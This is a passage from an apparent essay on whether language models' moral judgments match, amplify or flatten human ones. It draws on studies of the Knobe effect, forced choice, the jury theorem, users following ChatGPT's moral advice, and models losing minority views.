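A model may also treat the changed detail as more important than people do. Unanimous yes–no answers can't show this, because a model that follows the majority and a model that reacts more strongly would both answer yes 100% of the time in one version of the scenario and 0% in the other. Ratings are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 10, the post-trained Gemma-2-27B rated harmful side effects 6.07 points more intentional than helpful ones, compared with 3.15 points for people. The model's average rating for harm was also well above the human average, which makes the larger difference harder to explain as choosing the majority's answer.

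Forced choice can make a small difference look large. A model that leans slightly against an action in one version of a story and slightly in favour in another will reverse its verdict completely if it must answer "yes" or "no". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on everyday dilemmas that varied how the story was told and how four models had to give their verdicts. Changes to the answer procedure reversed more verdicts than any change to the story did.

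The same problem affects research on judging character from faces. People readily infer from a face that someone is competent or trustworthy, although such judgments have little or no basis in reality. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person was more competent. It reliably chose the face that people would choose. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so even more often. A model that always picks the same face might rate that person far more competent or only slightly more, so Lehr and colleagues also ran a version with rating scales, on which a model can give both faces the same score.

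The yes–no bias is not an amplified human effect in any of these senses, because people hardly show it. A model that always gave the majority's answer could turn a tiny human leaning towards "no" into a large one, but only in dilemmas where people are almost evenly divided, because elsewhere the majority would favour the same action under both wordings. The bias counts against a model on both standards, since it makes the model less like people and the word "no" is not a moral reason.

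### When unanimity improves the answers

A model that always gives the majority's answer improves on people only if the majority is right. The table applies three views of intentional action to Knobe's figures.

| What makes a side effect intentional | Correct answers: harm / help | People who are correct: harm / help | Unanimous model's accuracy: harm / help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing it, if it is bad | Yes / no | 82% / 77% | 100% / 100% |
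| Aiming at it | No / no | 18% / 77% | 0% / 100% |
| Foreseeing it, good or bad | Yes / yes | 82% / 23% | 100% / 0% |

On the first view, which is close to Knobe's, the model's average accuracy is 100% and people's is 79.5%. On the other two views, the model averages 50%, close to people's 47.5% and 52.5%. But the model makes all its mistakes on one story. If acting intentionally requires aiming at the result, 18% of people judge the indifferent chairman correctly when he does harm, and the model never does. Anyone who relied on the model to judge people accused of intentional harm would get cases like the chairman's wrong.

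A stronger reaction needs a different test, because a real moral reason can justify a difference without justifying a larger one. Let *h* be the human gap between two versions of a case, *m* the model's larger gap, and *t* the gap that the moral difference justifies. The model is closer to the truth than people are if

*t* > (*h* + *m*) / 2.

For Gemma-2-27B, the midpoint between the human and model gaps is (3.15 + 6.07)/2, or 4.61. The model's gap is therefore closer to the correct one only if harmful side effects should be rated more than 4.61 points higher than helpful ones. If the Knobe effect is an error, *t* is 0 and the model's gap is almost three points further from the truth than the human gap.

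An effect that appears only under forced choice is weak evidence of what the model would advise in a conversation. It still matters for products that show users only a verdict, because those products also force the model to choose.

### Why a large majority may still be wrong

Condorcet's jury theorem offers some support for unanimity. For an odd number *n* of independent judges who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

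Σₖ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. With 101 judges, this gives the 98% and 2% mentioned earlier for a *p* of 60% and 40%. A model that always gives the majority's answer is like a jury that announces only its verdict. If most people are slightly better than chance at judging a kind of case, the model will be much better than a typical person. If they are slightly worse than chance, it will be much worse. The theorem doesn't help us tell which situation we are in.

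Majority voting also helps little when one wording pushes every judge the same way. Suppose a question has two equally common wordings, and each judge is right 80% of the time under one and 40% under the other, or 60% overall. A majority of 101 judges is almost always right under the first wording but right only 2% of the time under the second. On average the jury is right about 51% of the time, which is worse than a single judge, and adding more judges brings its accuracy closer to 50%.

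The disease problem has the same structure, because most people chose the certain option when the wording mentioned lives saved but not when it mentioned deaths. Whichever option is better, a model that always gave the majority's answer would be right under exactly one wording, however many people the researchers had asked.

Repeated answers from a single model are even less like the votes of independent judges. Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its political orientation 1,030 times with the answer options in each of two orders. In one order, 99.6% of its answers were conservative, and in the other, 99.3% were liberal. Almeida and colleagues found no such reversal in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 or Llama 2, whose answers were always moderate. But their unanimity was no better as evidence, because a hundred answers from one model come from the same training and the same prompt.

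### One adviser for many people

Suppose 1,000 people have the same moral problem and each asks a different adviser, who has a 20% chance of being wrong. About 200 of them will get bad advice. If they all ask one model that has a 20% chance of being wrong and always gives the same answer, either nobody gets bad advice or all 1,000 do. The expected number is 200 in both situations. But people with different advisers may compare their advice and discover that something is wrong, while users of the model would find only agreement. However, if somebody does notice the model's error, the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

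The same applies to hiring. If many employers each slightly favour competent-looking faces, an applicant without such a face may still find an employer who doesn't, but if they all use a model that always picks the same face, the same applicants are rejected every time. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) cites a figure of about one billion messages a day from ChatGPT's users, so the potential reach is large.

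Shared errors matter more if people follow the model's advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether people do, using answers that ChatGPT gave two weeks after its release. They asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind.

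The researchers then randomly assigned 1,851 US residents to 24 conditions. Each person read one of the six answers and either the switch or the footbridge case. Half the conditions attributed the answer to ChatGPT and half to a "moral advisor". The analysis included only the 767 people (41%) who could afterwards identify both the source and the advice, so the results may not hold for less attentive readers.

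The advice influenced judgments in both cases, and in the footbridge case it changed which answer most people gave. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) gives the footbridge figures from the 2023 study alongside those from a new experiment with 1,269 people, in which some read the full answer and others read only its recommendation.

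| Footbridge experiment | Source named | Approved of pushing, advised to push | Approved of pushing, advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| 2023 study, with argument | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% |
| New study, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% |
| New study, with argument | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% |
| New study, no argument | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% |
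| New study, no argument | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% |

The advice worked just as well without an argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a hard choice. Naming ChatGPT as the source narrowed the gap in the 2023 study from 55 points to 38, a reduction just short of statistical significance, so a label offers limited protection at best. Most people also didn't notice the influence. In that study, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice, yet the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read.

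Krügel and colleagues criticise ChatGPT for its inconsistency, but consistent advice could have more effect on public opinion. On the 2023 figures, a chatbot that recommended pushing the man half the time would leave about 44% of its users in favour, the average of 63% and 25%. One that always advised against it would leave 25% in favour, so consistency would do more harm if that advice were wrong.

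Later studies also found that people follow such advice, though not always. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. Some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 people judged the switch and footbridge cases and then read an argument from ChatGPT against their own answer. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgment of the switch case and 37% their judgment of the footbridge case. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading a counterargument, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. People who had been less confident were more likely to reverse their judgment,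 but general trust in AI made no clear difference.

Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed came from AI, whatever the true source. Suspicion of AI may make people resist its advice, but people may also guess that an answer came from AI because they disagree with it.

### How long the influence lasts

The best evidence of lasting influence comes from Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from consequences. In the first week, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

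The researchers estimated each person's attachment to rules and to consequences separately. Immediately after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based version were more attached to rules than the other group (*d* = 0.90), and people who had talked to the utilitarian version were more attached to consequences (*d* = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Each version strengthened the attachment it argued for without clearly weakening the other.

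Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting shift as a sign that people had internalised the principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions. The researchers also built both versions to argue for one moral theory, which ordinary assistants do less consistently. However, a second experiment found that such shifts affected how people evaluated social and political policies, which memory of the dilemmas can't easily explain.

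*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, found a weaker effect. Robot advisers influenced choices as effectively as human advisers, but people often moved back towards their first preferences when they received different advice. If the same is true of language models, a model's influence should last longest where people receive no other advice, which is more likely when everyone consults the same model.

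Such influence would also complicate tests of human-likeness. If models change people's moral views, people's answers in later surveys will be closer to the models' own, and the models will seem more human-like without having changed.

### The loss of minority views

When a model stands in for research participants, unanimous answers are a fault even if the majority is right, because the researcher wants to know how people divide. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this division models lose, using 1,618 dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum and 51,776 judgments by its users, about 32 per dilemma. They asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the shares of human and model judgments that called the behaviour acceptable.

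The best individual models, all from OpenAI, differed from people by 25 percentage points on average. The difference was small where nearly everyone agreed but rose to about 34 points where people were almost evenly divided. In those dilemmas, even the best models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". A model that always gave the majority's verdict would show a similar pattern, differing from people by 5 points when 95% of them agree and by 45 points when 55% do.

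Adding variety artificially helped only a little. Drawing answers from all the models reduced the average difference to 22 points, and instructing a model to answer as people of various ages and genders didn't improve on the best ordinary results.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, so the models mostly repeated people's common reasons and left out rarer ones. When the researchers prompted models with sets of values drawn from people's explanations, the models' verdicts matched the human split much better.

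Rare answers can be the most useful ones for a theory. For example, some of the support for the idea that "intentionally" has two senses comes from the explanations of people who, like 18% of Knobe's participants, denied that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. A researcher who had used GPT-4 instead would have received the same answer to the harm story every time and had no dissenters to question. Collecting some human answers can correct the model's estimate of the average, but researchers would still have to ask the dissenters for their reasons.
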